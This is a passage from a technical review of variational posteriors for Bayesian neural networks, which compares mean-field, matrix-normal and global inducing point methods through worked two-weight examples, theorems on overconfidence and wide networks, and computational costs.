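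Noisy KFAC (Zhang et al., 2018) uses a KFAC optimiser to fit a matrix-normal posterior. It adds noise to the weights during training and takes the covariance from a running estimate of the curvature. This averages the curvature over sampled networks, whereas the KFAC Laplace approximation measures it at one trained network. *Liberty or Depth* (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020) reports that a forward pass through a layer with K inputs and K outputs takes computation of order K² for mean-field posteriors and K³ for noisy KFAC and matrix-normal posteriors.

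Local inducing points define a layer's posterior through a small regression problem. Layer l has k learned inputs, stacked in a matrix Z_l, and k learned target values for each of its output units, called pseudo-outputs. A diagonal matrix Λ_l holds a learned precision for each point. With prior variance α², the weights into a unit with pseudo-outputs v have the Bayesian linear regression posterior

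covariance Σ_l = (I/α² + Z_lᵀΛ_l Z_l)⁻¹ and mean Σ_l Z_lᵀΛ_l v.

The layers are independent because Z_l is fixed once training ends. In the network, the inputs to layer l are the outputs of the layers below, which vary with the sampled weights. Global inducing points replace Z_l with those sampled outputs.

| Family | Correlated weights | Numbers stored for m inputs and n outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
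| Mean-field | None | 2mn |
| Matrix-normal, noisy KFAC | All pairs within a layer, in Kronecker form | About mn + m² + n² |
| Local inducing points | Weights into the same unit | k(m + n + 1) |
| Full covariance per layer | All pairs within a layer | About (mn)² |

### The two-weight network with independent layers

The two-weight network has one weight per layer, so all of these families reduce to an independent Gaussian for each weight. Let both have mean m and variance v. Because the weights are independent, the expected squared error is (1 − m²)² + 2m²v + v², and the ELBO is

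1.38 − 50[(1 − m²)² + 2m²v + v²] − (m² + v − 1 − log v),

where 1.38 is the constant in the Gaussian log likelihood. Setting both derivatives to zero gives m² + v = 0.99 and 1/v = 1 + 100(m² + v) = 100. The variances are therefore 0.01, the squared means are 0.98, and the ELBO is −4.22.

A non-Gaussian approximation would do no better as long as it kept the weights independent. Averaging the log posterior over a fixed distribution of w1 gives a quadratic in w2, so the best distribution for w2 is Gaussian. The same holds with w1 and w2 swapped.

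The log evidence is −2.00, so the gap is 2.22 nats. Covering only one of the two mirror-image ridges accounts for ln 2, or 0.69, and has no effect on predictions. The other 1.52 nats arise because q is too narrow along the ridge, with a standard deviation of only 0.10 for each weight, compared with about 0.48 under the true posterior. If w1 varied more while w2 stayed independent of it, most sampled products of the two weights would fit the data poorly.

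Allowing the two weights to correlate recovers 0.94 of the 1.52 nats lost. The remaining 0.58 nats are lost by approximating a curved ridge with a Gaussian. The best correlated Gaussian has an ELBO of −3.27, with a correlation of −0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.22 for each weight.

| Distribution over the weights | Mean prediction at x = 1 | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True posterior | 0.99 | 0.10 |
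| Independent Gaussians, variational | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Correlated Gaussian, variational | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| Correlated Gaussian, sampled Laplace with the GGN | 0.49 | 0.71 |

The last two rows use the same family of distributions. The variational fit is better because weights that fit the data poorly lower the ELBO, so training makes the Gaussian shorter and moves its centre slightly outwards. But the variational solution with independent weights is almost the same as the diagonal Laplace approximation.

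### Uncertainty between clusters of data

Independence can also make a network overconfident. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved a limit for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and an independent Gaussian for every weight and bias. Take two inputs p and q on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it, and a point r between them that is closer to the origin than either. Then

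Var[f(r)] ≤ Var[f(p)] + Var[f(q)].

The bound also holds on lines that cross one of the coordinate planes x_d = 0 at a right angle, with distance measured to the plane instead of the origin. If training data make the network's uncertainty low at p and q, its uncertainty must also be low at r, even if there are no data near r. The theorem depends only on the family of distributions, so a different prior or a better optimiser cannot remove the limit.

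The proof splits the output variance into two parts. Given the hidden layer's weights, the output variance is

Σ_i Var[w_i] ReLU(a_i(x))² + Var[b],

where a_i(x) is the input to hidden unit i, w_i its output weight and b the output bias. Each squared term is convex in x, so this part cannot peak between p and q. It has no cross terms because the output weights are independent. Correlated output weights could add negative terms, which would allow a peak.

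The other part, the variance from the hidden layer's weights, equals Σ_i E[w_i]² Var[ReLU(a_i(x))], because the hidden units have independent incoming weights. Foong, Burt and colleagues show in the supplement to their paper that, along such a line, each unit's variance rises with distance from the origin on one side, and is at least as large at each point on that side as at its mirror image on the other. The variance at r is therefore no larger than the variance at whichever of p and q lies on that side. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

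The exact posterior does not have this limit. On a regression problem with two clusters of data, Foong and colleagues found much more uncertainty between the clusters than near them, using HMC and exact inference in an infinitely wide network. Mean-field inference gave as little uncertainty between the clusters as near them.

The derivation suggests that modelling correlations within each layer might be enough to fix the overconfidence. Ritter and colleagues ran a similar test in one dimension, using a full-covariance Gaussian for each layer and treating the layers as independent. This approximation captured the extra uncertainty between the clusters better than mean-field did. Though it is only one small example, it suggests that the overconfidence comes mainly from treating the weights within a layer as independent.

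With two hidden layers, the limit disappears in principle. Foong and colleagues proved that a wide enough mean-field network can approximate any continuous mean and variance functions on a bounded region. In their construction, the second hidden layer has two units and the weights below it are almost fixed. One unit computes the desired mean, shifted to be non-negative, and has an output weight close to 1. The other computes the square root of the desired variance, and its output weight has mean 0 and variance 1.

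Training did not find mean-field distributions with the right mean and variance. In networks of several depths with 50 units per layer, the standard deviation between the clusters was often about ten times too small, and extra layers did not help. When the researchers started training from a mean-field distribution that already had the right mean and variance, maximising the ELBO removed the extra uncertainty between the clusters. The objective was therefore at least partly responsible.

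This kind of overconfidence can lead to poor choices of training data. Foong and colleagues used predictive variance to choose 50 training examples, one at a time, from a dataset on ship propulsion. With one hidden layer, the mean-field network's test error was 0.94 with the chosen examples and 0.15 with random ones (always predicting the average gives an error of about 1). Exact inference in the infinitely wide network gave 0.04 with chosen examples and 0.12 with random ones. With four hidden layers, the mean-field errors were 0.31 and 0.32 respectively, so choosing examples by variance made no clear difference.

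### Whether depth can replace correlations

Farquhar and colleagues argue that deep networks need correlated weights much less than shallow ones do, because adding layers can have the same effect as correlating the weights. They start with networks that have no activation functions, where the product of the weight matrices determines the output. With three or more layers, independent weights can produce a nonzero covariance between any two entries of this product. For example, if A and C are fixed and the entries of B are independent normal variables with variance 1, each entry of the product ABC is a weighted sum of the same entries of B. The entries of the product are therefore correlated, and the product has a matrix-normal distribution. A deeper mean-field network can therefore reproduce the predictions of any linear network with matrix-normal weights.

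Farquhar and colleagues could extend part of this result to networks with ReLU-like activations because these networks are linear near any input. The extension requires an activation function that does not output zero over a whole range of inputs, which excludes ReLU itself. They don't show that depth can reproduce every possible covariance.

They also checked whether the weights in the true posterior become less correlated as the network gets deeper. They ran HMC on networks of about 1,000 weights with one to ten hidden layers, trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They then fitted two Gaussians to samples from one mode, one with a full covariance, including correlations between layers, and one with a diagonal covariance. The extra error of the diagonal Gaussian was large with one hidden layer and fell rapidly as they added more.

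This experiment is their most direct evidence on dependence between layers, but it has two weaknesses. Every chain started at the optimum of a mean-field fit, so the samples may favour regions where the weights are nearly independent. The ReLU networks' accuracy also fell from 99% with one hidden layer to 75% with ten, so the samples from the deepest networks are unreliable.

Farquhar later examined the HMC samples that Izmailov and colleagues had drawn from much larger networks. Most layers of the film-review network had a nearly diagonal covariance, while the middle and later layers of the image classifier showed more correlation. Each chain had only 150 to 400 samples. Farquhar calculated covariances only within layers, and only for layers of up to 1,000 weights, so these results provide no evidence about dependence between layers.

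On the small Iris dataset of flower measurements, a full-covariance posterior predicted better than a mean-field one in networks with one hidden layer but not in deeper ones. The full-covariance posterior still assumed independent layers, so the experiment could not measure the value of modelling dependence between them. The layers were also only four units wide, and the researchers kept the best 10 of 100 training runs.

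Farquhar and colleagues collected ImageNet results from earlier papers. VOGN is a mean-field variational method. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights from the late stages of ordinary training. In each pair of figures below, the diagonal method comes first.

| Network | Diagonal method | Method with correlations | Accuracy | Test loss | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | VOGN | Noisy KFAC (matrix-normal) | 67.4% and 66.4% | 1.37 and 1.44 | 0.029 and 0.080 |
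| DenseNet-161 | SWAG (diagonal) | SWAG (low-rank) | 78.6% and 78.6% | 0.86 and 0.83 | 0.046 and 0.020 |
| ResNet-152 | SWAG (diagonal) | SWAG (low-rank) | 80.0% and 79.1% | 0.86 and 0.82 | 0.057 and 0.028 |

They conclude that the covariance matters little in large models. That is reasonable for accuracy, but low-rank SWAG roughly halved the calibration error on both networks. It is also the only method in the table that can correlate weights in different layers. The comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from correlations between layers rather than within them.

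Farquhar and colleagues also trained a mean-field network with three hidden layers that was visibly less certain between two clusters of data, though the effect was weaker than with HMC. They tried a range of weightings of the prior against the data, whereas Foong and colleagues maximised the standard ELBO. The two results are compatible, because a family can contain a good approximation that maximising the ELBO does not find. Later experiments on deep linear networks test more directly how much worse the approximation becomes when layers are treated as independent.

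### Wide networks that ignore the data

*Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some networks, the predictions of the mean-field posterior that maximizes the ELBO converge to those of the prior as the width M grows, whereas the exact posterior continues to fit the data. The theorem holds for any fixed dataset and depth. It assumes Gaussian noise, standard normal priors, an odd activation function (φ(−z) = −φ(z)) such as tanh, and division by √M at each hidden layer's output.

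For one hidden layer and D input dimensions, the main step is a bound on the mean prediction:

‖E[f(x)]‖ ≤ 2(1 + ‖x‖/√D) · KL(q ‖ p) / √M.

Because the layers are independent, the mean output is the mean output weights times the mean activations, divided by √M. An odd function of a zero-mean Gaussian averages to zero, so the mean activations can be large only if the hidden layer's weights or biases have large means. But the norm of the means in each layer is at most √(2·KL), and the KL of the best q stays below a limit that doesn't depend on M, because its ELBO must be at least as high as the prior's. The mean prediction therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√M.

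This step assumes that the layers are independent of each other, but not that the weights within a layer are. The limit on the norm of the means holds for a Gaussian with any covariance, so the bound also applies to matrix-normal and local inducing point posteriors.

We can calculate the effect exactly for a version of the two-weight network with width M, f(x) = (1/√M) Σ_k w2_k·w1_k·x, using the same priors and the same observation, y = 1 at x = 1. Under the best distribution with independent layers, the mean prediction at x = 1 is 0.99 − √M/100 for M up to 9,801 and 0 for any larger M.

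| Width M | Mean prediction at x = 1 | Standard deviation | ELBO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.14 | −4.2 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.63 | −39 |
| 2,500 | 0.49 | 0.97 | −85 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.99 | −98 |

The exact posterior predicts 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.10 at every width, and the log evidence of the wide networks is about −1.42. In the mean-field solution, one hidden unit produces the whole mean prediction. To predict 1, the means of its two weights must multiply to √M. This adds √M to the penalty, while the better fit gains at most 50 nats. The other units add noise to the output, and reducing it would require narrowing the distributions of thousands of weights.

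Correlating weights within each layer does not help in this network, because the optimality conditions for Gaussians with any covariance inside each layer give the same solution, up to a rotation of the hidden units. The whole loss therefore comes from treating the layers as independent. If the output weights could depend on the sampled hidden weights, the approximation could leave the hidden layer at its prior and fit the output layer to the features each sample produced. For wide networks, this approximation has an ELBO close to the log evidence.

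Coker and colleagues say that the theorem's bounds are too loose for the widths people normally train, although they observed faster convergence than the bounds require. In a test with two data points, the mean prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior's at widths above 1,000. The theorem also fails for ReLU, and they constructed a dataset on which wide ReLU networks do not revert to the prior. On their other ReLU datasets, wider networks still tended to fit worse, but it was unclear whether they were converging to the prior.

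### Symmetries and the bound

Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, attribute part of the problem to changes in the weights that leave the likelihood the same. Their main example is a linear model that predicts the average of K weights, each with prior variance K so that the prediction has prior variance 1. Raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount leaves the prediction unchanged, so the weights are negatively correlated in the exact posterior.

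With one observation and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the exact predictive variance is 0.0099 for every K. The mean-field approximation gives K/(K + 100), which is 0.5 for K = 100 and 0.99 for K = 10,000. The mean prediction is still correct in this model. The model has only one layer, so the error in the variance comes from ignoring correlations within a layer.

Kurle and colleagues compare a mean-field distribution q₀ with a distribution q_mix that also covers every equivalent setting of the weights. Under their conditions, the two fit the data equally well, but the ELBO of q_mix is higher by KL(q₀ ‖ q_mix), which they call the invariance gap. The gap is zero if q₀ equals the prior, so maximising the mean-field ELBO favours solutions close to the prior. In the linear model with one observation, a q₀ that fits the data as well as the exact posterior has a gap of about 1.8 nats for every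 weight after the first.

They confirmed their conditions for permutations and for shifts like the one in the linear model, but not for the rescaling that creates ridges. They also had no efficient way to calculate the gap for networks with several layers. *On symmetries in variational Bayesian neural networks* (2021) instead adds fixed skip connections to the network that break the permutation symmetry.

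*Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* corrects for permutations by averaging the mean-field distribution over all orderings of the hidden units. It estimates the new KL term by sampling to avoid summing over every ordering. In experiments, this gave better predictions and a higher ELBO than ordinary mean-field. The correction is most useful when equivalent modes are close together. In a test with two equal Gaussian peaks, the best single Gaussian was centred halfway between them until they were about five standard deviations apart.

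The averaged distribution makes the layers dependent, because the orderings in neighbouring layers must match. The equivalent in the two-weight network is to mix the mean-field solution with its mirror image, so that both weights have the same sign. This raises the ELBO by ln 2, from −4.22 to −3.52, and leaves the predictions unchanged. The weights are still independent within each ridge, so the mixture does not recover the 1.52 nats due to the lost width.

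## Global inducing points: building the posterior one layer at a time

Mean-field, matrix-normal and local inducing point posteriors fix every layer's distribution before sampling begins. Global inducing point methods instead sample the first layer's weights, use them to compute a distribution for the second layer, sample from that, and continue up to the last layer. Ober and Aitchison (2021), in *Global inducing point variational posteriors for Bayesian neural networks*, arrived at this scheme by asking what the best distribution over the last layer is, given sampled values for all the layers below it.

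### The best distribution for the top layer

Let W_L be the top layer's weights and W_< the weights of all the layers below. The chain rule of probability lets us write any approximation as q(W_<) q(W_L|W_<), and the ELBO then separates into

ELBO = E_q(W_<)[ log p(y|W_<) − KL( q(W_L|W_<) ‖ p(W_L|W_<, D) ) ] − KL( q(W_<) ‖ p(W_<) ).

Here p(y|W_<) is the probability of the training targets y for one setting of the lower layers, averaged over the top layer's prior. The top layer's distribution, q(W_L|W_<), appears only in the first KL divergence, which is zero when q(W_L|W_<) equals the true conditional posterior. Using the true conditional posterior is therefore optimal whatever distribution the lower layers have, and this result does not depend on a restrictive family of distributions.

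For regression with Gaussian noise, the true conditional is the Bayesian linear regression posterior, with the activations just below the top layer as features. These features change with every sample of the lower layers, so the top layer depends on the layers below. Ober and Aitchison do not consider this result surprising, but they knew of no earlier use of it for inference in Bayesian neural networks. In classification, the true conditional is still optimal but has no closed form, so the top layer needs an approximation too.

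With the optimal top layer in place, the first KL divergence vanishes and the ELBO depends only on q(W_<). We can test how well the top layer does alone by leaving the lower layers at their prior. In the two-weight network this works badly, because w1 is often close to zero, where no plausible w2 fits the observation. The ELBO is −6.20, compared with −4.22 for the best independent Gaussians. In the version with M hidden units, the randomness averages out, and the ELBO rises to −1.49 at M = 10 and −1.42 at M = 100, where the best posterior with independent layers has an ELBO of −39.

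That example has one data point and no activation function, so random features are good enough. A network that has to learn useful features needs a better distribution below the top layer. One option is to use a mean-field posterior for the lower layers and the regression for the top layer. Ober and Aitchison include this hybrid, which requires less computation, in their experiments. It makes the top layer depend on the layers below but leaves those layers independent of one another.

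### Inventing data for the hidden layers

The same regression does not work at every layer, for two reasons. Passing the whole training set through the network for each sample takes too much computation when the dataset is large, and hidden layers have no targets to regress onto. The exact conditional posterior of a hidden layer averages over all the layers above it and has no closed form.

Ober and Aitchison replace the training inputs with k learned inputs, the rows of a matrix U₀, and give each layer l learned pseudo-outputs V_l and a learned precision matrix Λ_l. The inducing inputs pass through the same sampled weights as the data:

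Z₁ = U₀ and Z_(l+1) = ReLU(Z_l W_l).

Given the layers below, the weights into unit j of layer l have a Gaussian distribution with

covariance Σ_l = (I/α² + Z_lᵀΛ_l Z_l)⁻¹ and mean Σ_l Z_lᵀΛ_l v_j,

where α² is the prior variance of each weight and v_j is the column of V_l for that unit. Local inducing points use the same two formulas, but there Z_l is a learned constant. Here it is a function of the weights already drawn, so a different first layer leads to a different distribution for the second.

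Bayes' rule would give these formulas if we had observed the layer producing the values v_j at the inputs Z_l, with noise of precision Λ_l. A large precision makes the layer reproduce its pseudo-outputs closely, and zero precision at every point returns it to its prior. If the inducing inputs are the training inputs, and the top layer's pseudo-outputs and precision are the real targets and the real noise precision, the top layer's conditional posterior is exact.

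The chain rule can express any joint distribution one layer at a time, so this factorisation introduces no approximation. The approximation comes from making each conditional distribution Gaussian and letting it depend on the lower layers only through the activations of the k inducing inputs. The exact conditional depends on the activations of every training input.

### The algorithm

Training repeats the following steps for each layer, starting from the bottom with a running total of zero for the ELBO:

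1. Compute the covariance Σ_l and the means from Z_l, V_l and Λ_l.
2. Draw the weights W_l by multiplying standard normal noise by a matrix square root of Σ_l and adding the mean.
3. Add log p(W_l) − log q(W_l | layers below) to the running total.
4. Pass the inducing inputs and the current batch of data through W_l and the activation function.

After the top layer, the algorithm adds the log likelihood of the batch, scaled up to the size of the full dataset. The total is an unbiased estimate of the ELBO. Backpropagation then gives the gradients with respect to U₀ and every V_l and Λ_l. These gradients include the effect of the first layer's pseudo-outputs on the later layers' activations, as in any network, and also on the distributions from which the algorithm samples those layers' weights.

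Step 3 can be less noisy. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (Rochussen and Fortuin, 2026) replaces the sampled log ratio for each layer with the exact KL divergence between the layer's conditional distribution and its prior. Both distributions are Gaussian, so this divergence has a closed form given values for the lower layers. The only remaining randomness comes from those lower layers.

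Mean-field training commonly reduces noise by sampling each example's activations directly, which amounts to using separate weights for every example in the batch. This doesn't work with global inducing points. The data and the inducing inputs must pass through the same weights, because the next layer's distribution is correct only for the weights that produced Z_l.

Adam, the usual optimiser, also causes a practical problem because it changes every parameter by roughly the learning rate, whatever the parameter's size. A step of about 10⁻⁴ hardly affects a pseudo-output near 1 but can double a parameter of 10⁻⁴ or reverse its sign. Ober and Aitchison therefore keep all the learned quantities at a scale of about 1. When they combine the method with mean-field layers, whose mean weights are much smaller, they store those means scaled up and scale them back down during the forward pass.

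### What it learns and what it costs

The number of parameters the global method learns depends on the number of inducing points. Ignoring biases, a network with one input, two hidden layers of 50 units and one output has 2,600 weights, so a mean-field posterior has 5,200 parameters. With 100 inducing points and diagonal precision matrices, the global method has about 10,500, nearly all of them pseudo-outputs. In wider networks, the global method has fewer parameters than mean-field. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, mean-field needs two million parameters, while the same 100 inducing points need about 100,000 pseudo-outputs.

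Ober and Aitchison tried different numbers of inducing points on a one-dimensional problem with 40 training examples in two clusters. Two points were too few, but the predictions hardly changed between 10 and 40. They expect more complicated datasets to need more inducing points.

Computation is the greater difficulty. For L layers of width n, k inducing points and a batch of B examples, Ober gives the cost of one pass as proportional to

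L(n³ + kn² + Bn²).

The first term comes from inverting an n × n matrix in each layer, the second from forming that matrix, and the third from running the data through the network. Mean-field inference has only the third term. With n = 1,000 and k = B = 100, the inversion takes about ten times as many operations as running the data through the network. If k is smaller than n, a standard matrix identity can replace the n × n inversion with a k × k one, which would remove the n³ term, but Ober's figure does not include this change.

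This computational complexity also holds only when all the units in a layer share one precision matrix, and so one covariance. In their small regression experiments, Ober and Aitchison gave each unit its own precision matrix, which in effect lets the network switch off unneeded units. Each of the n units then requires its own matrix inversion, which raises the first term to n⁴.

Computation grows linearly with the number of layers. The method never forms the joint covariance of all the weights, because each layer requires only its own matrix and the activations from the layer below.

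### Training data as inducing points

Ashman, Rochussen and Weller (2023), in *Amortised Inference in Neural Networks for Small-Scale Probabilistic Meta-Learning*, use the training inputs as the inducing inputs instead of learning them. A second neural network, the inference network, maps each training example to its pseudo-outputs and precisions for every layer. After training on a collection of related datasets, it can produce a posterior for a new dataset in one pass, without a separate optimisation.

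The drawback is that every layer's distribution now depends on the entire dataset, so Ashman and colleagues had to pass all of it through the network at once. Rochussen and Fortuin found a way round the memory limit. With a diagonal precision matrix, the inverse covariance of a layer is a sum over data points,

Σ_l⁻¹ = I/α² + Σ_n λ_n z_n z_nᵀ,

where z_n is the activation vector of example n entering the layer and λ_n is its precision. The sum can grow one batch at a time, and each batch can leave memory once it has contributed. The result is exactly the posterior from the full dataset. The batches must all finish at one layer before sampling can start, since the next layer's activations depend on the weights drawn. Rochussen and Fortuin also use the real targets at the top layer, so that for regression its conditional distribution is exact. The cost still grows steeply with width, and they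 leave larger uses of their model to future work.

### Gaussian layers and a curved posterior

Each layer's distribution is Gaussian given the layers below, but the joint distribution over all the weights is not. In a joint Gaussian, the mean of w2 given w1 must be a linear function of w1, and the variance can't depend on w1. Here both depend on Z_l, which changes with the weights below, and the inverse in the formula makes the dependence on those weights nonlinear.

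In the two-weight network, one inducing input at 1 is enough, and the inducing input to the second layer is w1 itself. If the second layer's pseudo-output is 1 and its precision is 100, matching the real observation, the conditional distribution of w2 given w1 is exact. As w1 goes from 0.5 to 1 to 2, the mean of w2 falls from 1.92 to 0.99 to 0.50, so the product of w1 and this mean stays close to 1. The output's standard deviation stays at about 0.10. Because the pseudo-output constrains the layer's output rather than w2 itself, w2 can change as much as necessary when w1 changes, which lets the approximation follow a curved ridge.

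The first layer has a fixed inducing input, so the distribution of w1 is an ordinary Gaussian. Maximising the ELBO numerically gives w1 a mean of 1.07 and a standard deviation of 0.32, which corresponds to a pseudo-output of about 1.2 with a precision of about 9.

| Distribution over the two weights | ELBO | Standard deviation of w1 | Standard deviation of w2 | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
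| Independent Gaussians | −4.22 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Correlated Gaussian | −3.27 | 0.22 | 0.22 | −0.90 |
| Global inducing points | −2.89 | 0.32 | 0.45 | −0.80 |
| One ridge of the true posterior | −2.69 | 0.48 | 0.48 | −0.85 |

At x = 1, the predicted output has mean 0.99 and standard deviation 0.10, the same as under the true posterior. The remaining gap of 0.20 nats comes entirely from the first layer, because the second is exact. The true distribution of w1 along the ridge is skewed, with a sharp drop towards zero and a long tail on the other side, and a Gaussian cannot match both. The approximation also treats the two weights differently, although the model is symmetric in them. In deeper networks, every hidden layer can add this kind of error.

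### Rotations and relabelled units

The construction also handles some of the symmetries that cause problems for other approximations. Suppose the activations entering a layer change from Z to ZR, where R is a rotation or a reordering of the hidden units. If every weight has the same prior variance, the covariance of the layer's weights becomes RᵀΣR and their mean is multiplied by Rᵀ. These changes cancel the R in ZR when the activations are multiplied by the weights, so the distribution of the layer's output stays the same. Ober and Aitchison describe this as partly accounting for the symmetries.

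Global inducing points only partially capture the symmetry between orderings of the hidden units, because the first layer's pseudo-outputs usually assign each unit a particular role, which selects one of many orderings. If the first layer keeps its prior, all orderings are equally likely and the second layer matches whichever one is sampled, so with one hidden layer the posterior covers every permuted copy of a mode. But the approximation usually loses this coverage as soon as the hidden units learn distinct features.

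Rochussen and Fortuin think that symmetry may explain more of the method's success than the links between layers do. A Gaussian with a full covariance over all the weights also links the layers, yet it fitted the posterior very poorly in their experiments. They suggest that a layer that receives the sampled outputs from below, and has its own pseudo-outputs, is only ever exposed to one of the equivalent modes. The two-weight network offers another possible explanation for the poor fit, since a correlated Gaussian confined to a single ridge still loses 0.58 nats there because it cannot bend. Under either explanation, allowing a nonzero covariance between layers is not enough for a good fit.

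### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image. Cutting the image into overlapping patches and treating each patch as a separate input turns the layer into an ordinary linear regression. For a 3 × 3 filter and 32 input channels, each patch is a vector of 288 numbers, and the covariance matrix for each output channel is 288 × 288.

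The inducing inputs are now whole images, and the pseudo-outputs are whole feature maps, with a value for every position and channel. A layer with 32 output channels and 500 inducing images of 32 × 32 pixels has about 16 million pseudo-output values, far more than its number of weights. These values only affect how closely the approximation matches the posterior, so they do not cause overfitting in the usual sense.

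Cutting out the patches explicitly would take about nine times as much memory for a 3 × 3 filter. Ober and Aitchison avoid this by computing the matrices Z_lᵀΛ_l Z_l and Z_lᵀΛ_l V_l directly. Leaving out the precision, an entry of the first matrix pairs channel c at offset δ within the patch with channel c′ at offset δ′:

Σ_i Σ_u x_(i,c,u+δ) · x_(i,c′,u+δ′),

where i runs over the inducing images and u over positions. If each image wraps around at its edges, only the difference δ′ − δ matters. A 3 × 3 filter has 81 pairs of offsets but only 25 different differences, and a standard convolution routine can compute all the sums by using the feature map both as the image and as the filter.

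Real image networks usually pad the edges with zeros instead of wrapping around. This causes no inconsistency, because the wrapped images are used only to define q, and any distribution q gives a valid lower bound on the log evidence. The data still pass through the network with its normal padding.

### Deep Gaussian processes

In a deep Gaussian process, each layer is a function drawn from a Gaussian process, and it takes the previous layer's outputs as its input. A Bayesian neural network with Gaussian priors is a special case, because averaging over the weights of one layer makes each unit's outputs at a set of inputs jointly Gaussian, with covariance α²ZZᵀ, where Z holds the activations entering the layer.

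In a general deep Gaussian process there are no weights, so the approximation describes the outputs at the inducing inputs, U_l, directly. Let K be the layer's prior covariance between those outputs, computed from U_(l−1). The distribution of the outputs of unit j given the layer below is then Gaussian with

covariance S_l = (K⁻¹ + Λ_l)⁻¹ and mean S_l Λ_l v_j.

Ober derives this from the weight version with a matrix identity, so both versions describe the same posterior. The algorithm is nearly the same too. At each layer, it draws U_l, adds log p(U_l|U_(l−1)) − log q(U_l|U_(l−1)) to the ELBO, and then draws the data's values at that layer from the Gaussian process conditioned on U_l. The terms for this last draw cancel because they are the same in q and the prior.

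For L layers of width n, computation time is proportional to Ln(k³ + Bk²), the same as for standard methods with local inducing points. The matrix to invert is k × k instead of n × n. A neural network cannot simply switch to this form to save computation, because its covariance α²ZZᵀ has rank at most n. When there are more inducing points than units, K has no inverse, and sampling the data's values given U_l becomes difficult.

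### Why shared inputs are not enough

Local inducing points, the standard choice for deep Gaussian processes, give an approximate posterior in which the functions at different layers are independent, as Ober and Aitchison point out. The literature can obscure this. For example, *Doubly Stochastic Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2017) says its algorithm does not force independence between the layers. That is true of the function values but not of the functions. Each layer's output depends on the output of the layer below, just as the activations in a mean-field network are dependent even though its weights are independent.

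*Compositional uncertainty in deep Gaussian processes* (Ustyuzhaninov, Kazlauskaite and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the effect of assuming independent layers with three layers that can each compute either x or −x. If the data require the whole stack to return x, the number of sign changes must be even, which leaves four valid combinations. An approximate posterior with independent layers cannot include all four without also including invalid ones. To fit the data every time, it must fix the sign of each layer, and so it loses the uncertainty about which layers change the sign.

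One of their remedies passes the inducing inputs through the network, as Ober and Aitchison do, so each layer's inducing outputs are the next layer's inducing inputs. However, it gives each layer's inducing outputs U_l a separate, independent distribution. The function at layer l depends on its inducing inputs U_(l−1) and its inducing outputs U_l. Functions at neighbouring layers are therefore dependent because they share one U, but the functions at layers l and l + 2 are independent because they share none and the U's are independent of each other.

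The difference can be seen in a chain of three weights, f(x) = w3·w2·w1·x, with the usual priors and the single observation y = 1 at x = 1. With an inducing input of 1, the inducing outputs are U₁ = w1, U₂ = w2·w1 and U₃ = w3·w2·w1, so w2 = U₂/U₁ and w3 = U₃/U₂.

Suppose w1 doubles from 1 to 2. Under the true posterior, the most probable value of each of the other two weights falls from about 1 to about 0.71. If the three U's are independent, U₂ keeps the same distribution whatever w1 is, so the second weight must halve and the third does not change. The output still fits the data, but these weights have a lower prior probability than if the second and third had shrunk equally.

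Ober and Aitchison's posterior avoids this because the distribution of U₂ depends on U₁. A high precision at the second layer would still hold U₂ near its pseudo-output, so w2 would again make nearly the whole adjustment. But with a precision of about 1.6, the mean of w2 falls to about 0.7 times its original value when w1 doubles. U₂ then rises to about 1.4 times its original value, and the third layer's regression lowers w3 to compensate. Training can change the precision, and therefore how the layers share the adjustment.

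## Where global inducing points fail, and methods that respond

Some limits of global inducing points follow from the formulas, so they hold for any dataset and any amount of training. Researchers found others by experiment, and better optimisation or hardware might remove those.

### One Gaussian per layer

In the two-weight network, all the error comes from the first layer. The true distribution of w1 has two equal peaks, at about ±0.78, but the approximation uses a single Gaussian. If that Gaussian lies on one side of zero, the ELBO is at least ln 2 below the log evidence. A Gaussian that covers both peaks does worse, because much of its probability lies between them, near w1 = 0. The best Gaussian centred on zero has an ELBO of −4.80, while the best one-sided Gaussian has −2.89. An equal mixture of that one-sided Gaussian and its mirror image would have an ELBO of −2.20.

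The gap between the ELBO and the log marginal likelihood grows with depth. A chain of L weights has 2^(L−1) sign patterns that give a positive product. Each layer's distribution given the layers below is a single Gaussian, which normally concentrates on one sign, so the whole approximation covers only one pattern. The gap is then at least (L − 1) ln 2, or about 6.2 nats for ten layers. Every pattern gives the same predictions, so the gap matters only for comparing models by their ELBO.

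Some peaks, however, differ in more than how they label the same function. Two different sets of first-layer features may fit the data about equally well but lead to different predictions on new inputs. A Gaussian first layer usually settles on one set, and the layers above can adapt only to that set.

### Labels instead of measurements

With class labels, the top layer's regression is no longer exact. The layer needs learned pseudo-outputs, and no fixed set of them is right for every sample of the lower layers' weights.

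Suppose the observation in the two-weight network is a yes-or-no label at x = 1, the label is "yes", and the model gives "yes" the probability 1/(1 + exp(−w2·w1)). When w1 is small, a pseudo-output of 2 with a precision of ¼ gives w2 almost exactly the right distribution. At w1 = 3, the same pseudo-output gives w2 a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.55, while the exact values are 0.69 and 0.72. The mismatch arises because the pseudo-output acts as a regression target, which determines the size of the output, so a larger w1 requires a smaller w2. The label mostly determines the output's sign, so w2 can take almost any positive value when w1 is large. Training can find a compromise across values of w1, but the Gaussian formula cannot match the exact distribution at all of them.

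### Too few inducing points

The number of inducing points limits what a layer can learn. If a layer has n inputs and k inducing points, the data enter its covariance formula only through the k activation vectors in Z_l. If k is smaller than n, at least n − k directions in the space of each unit's incoming weights keep their full prior variance, and the mean weights have no component in those directions. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 100 inducing points has at least 900 such directions.

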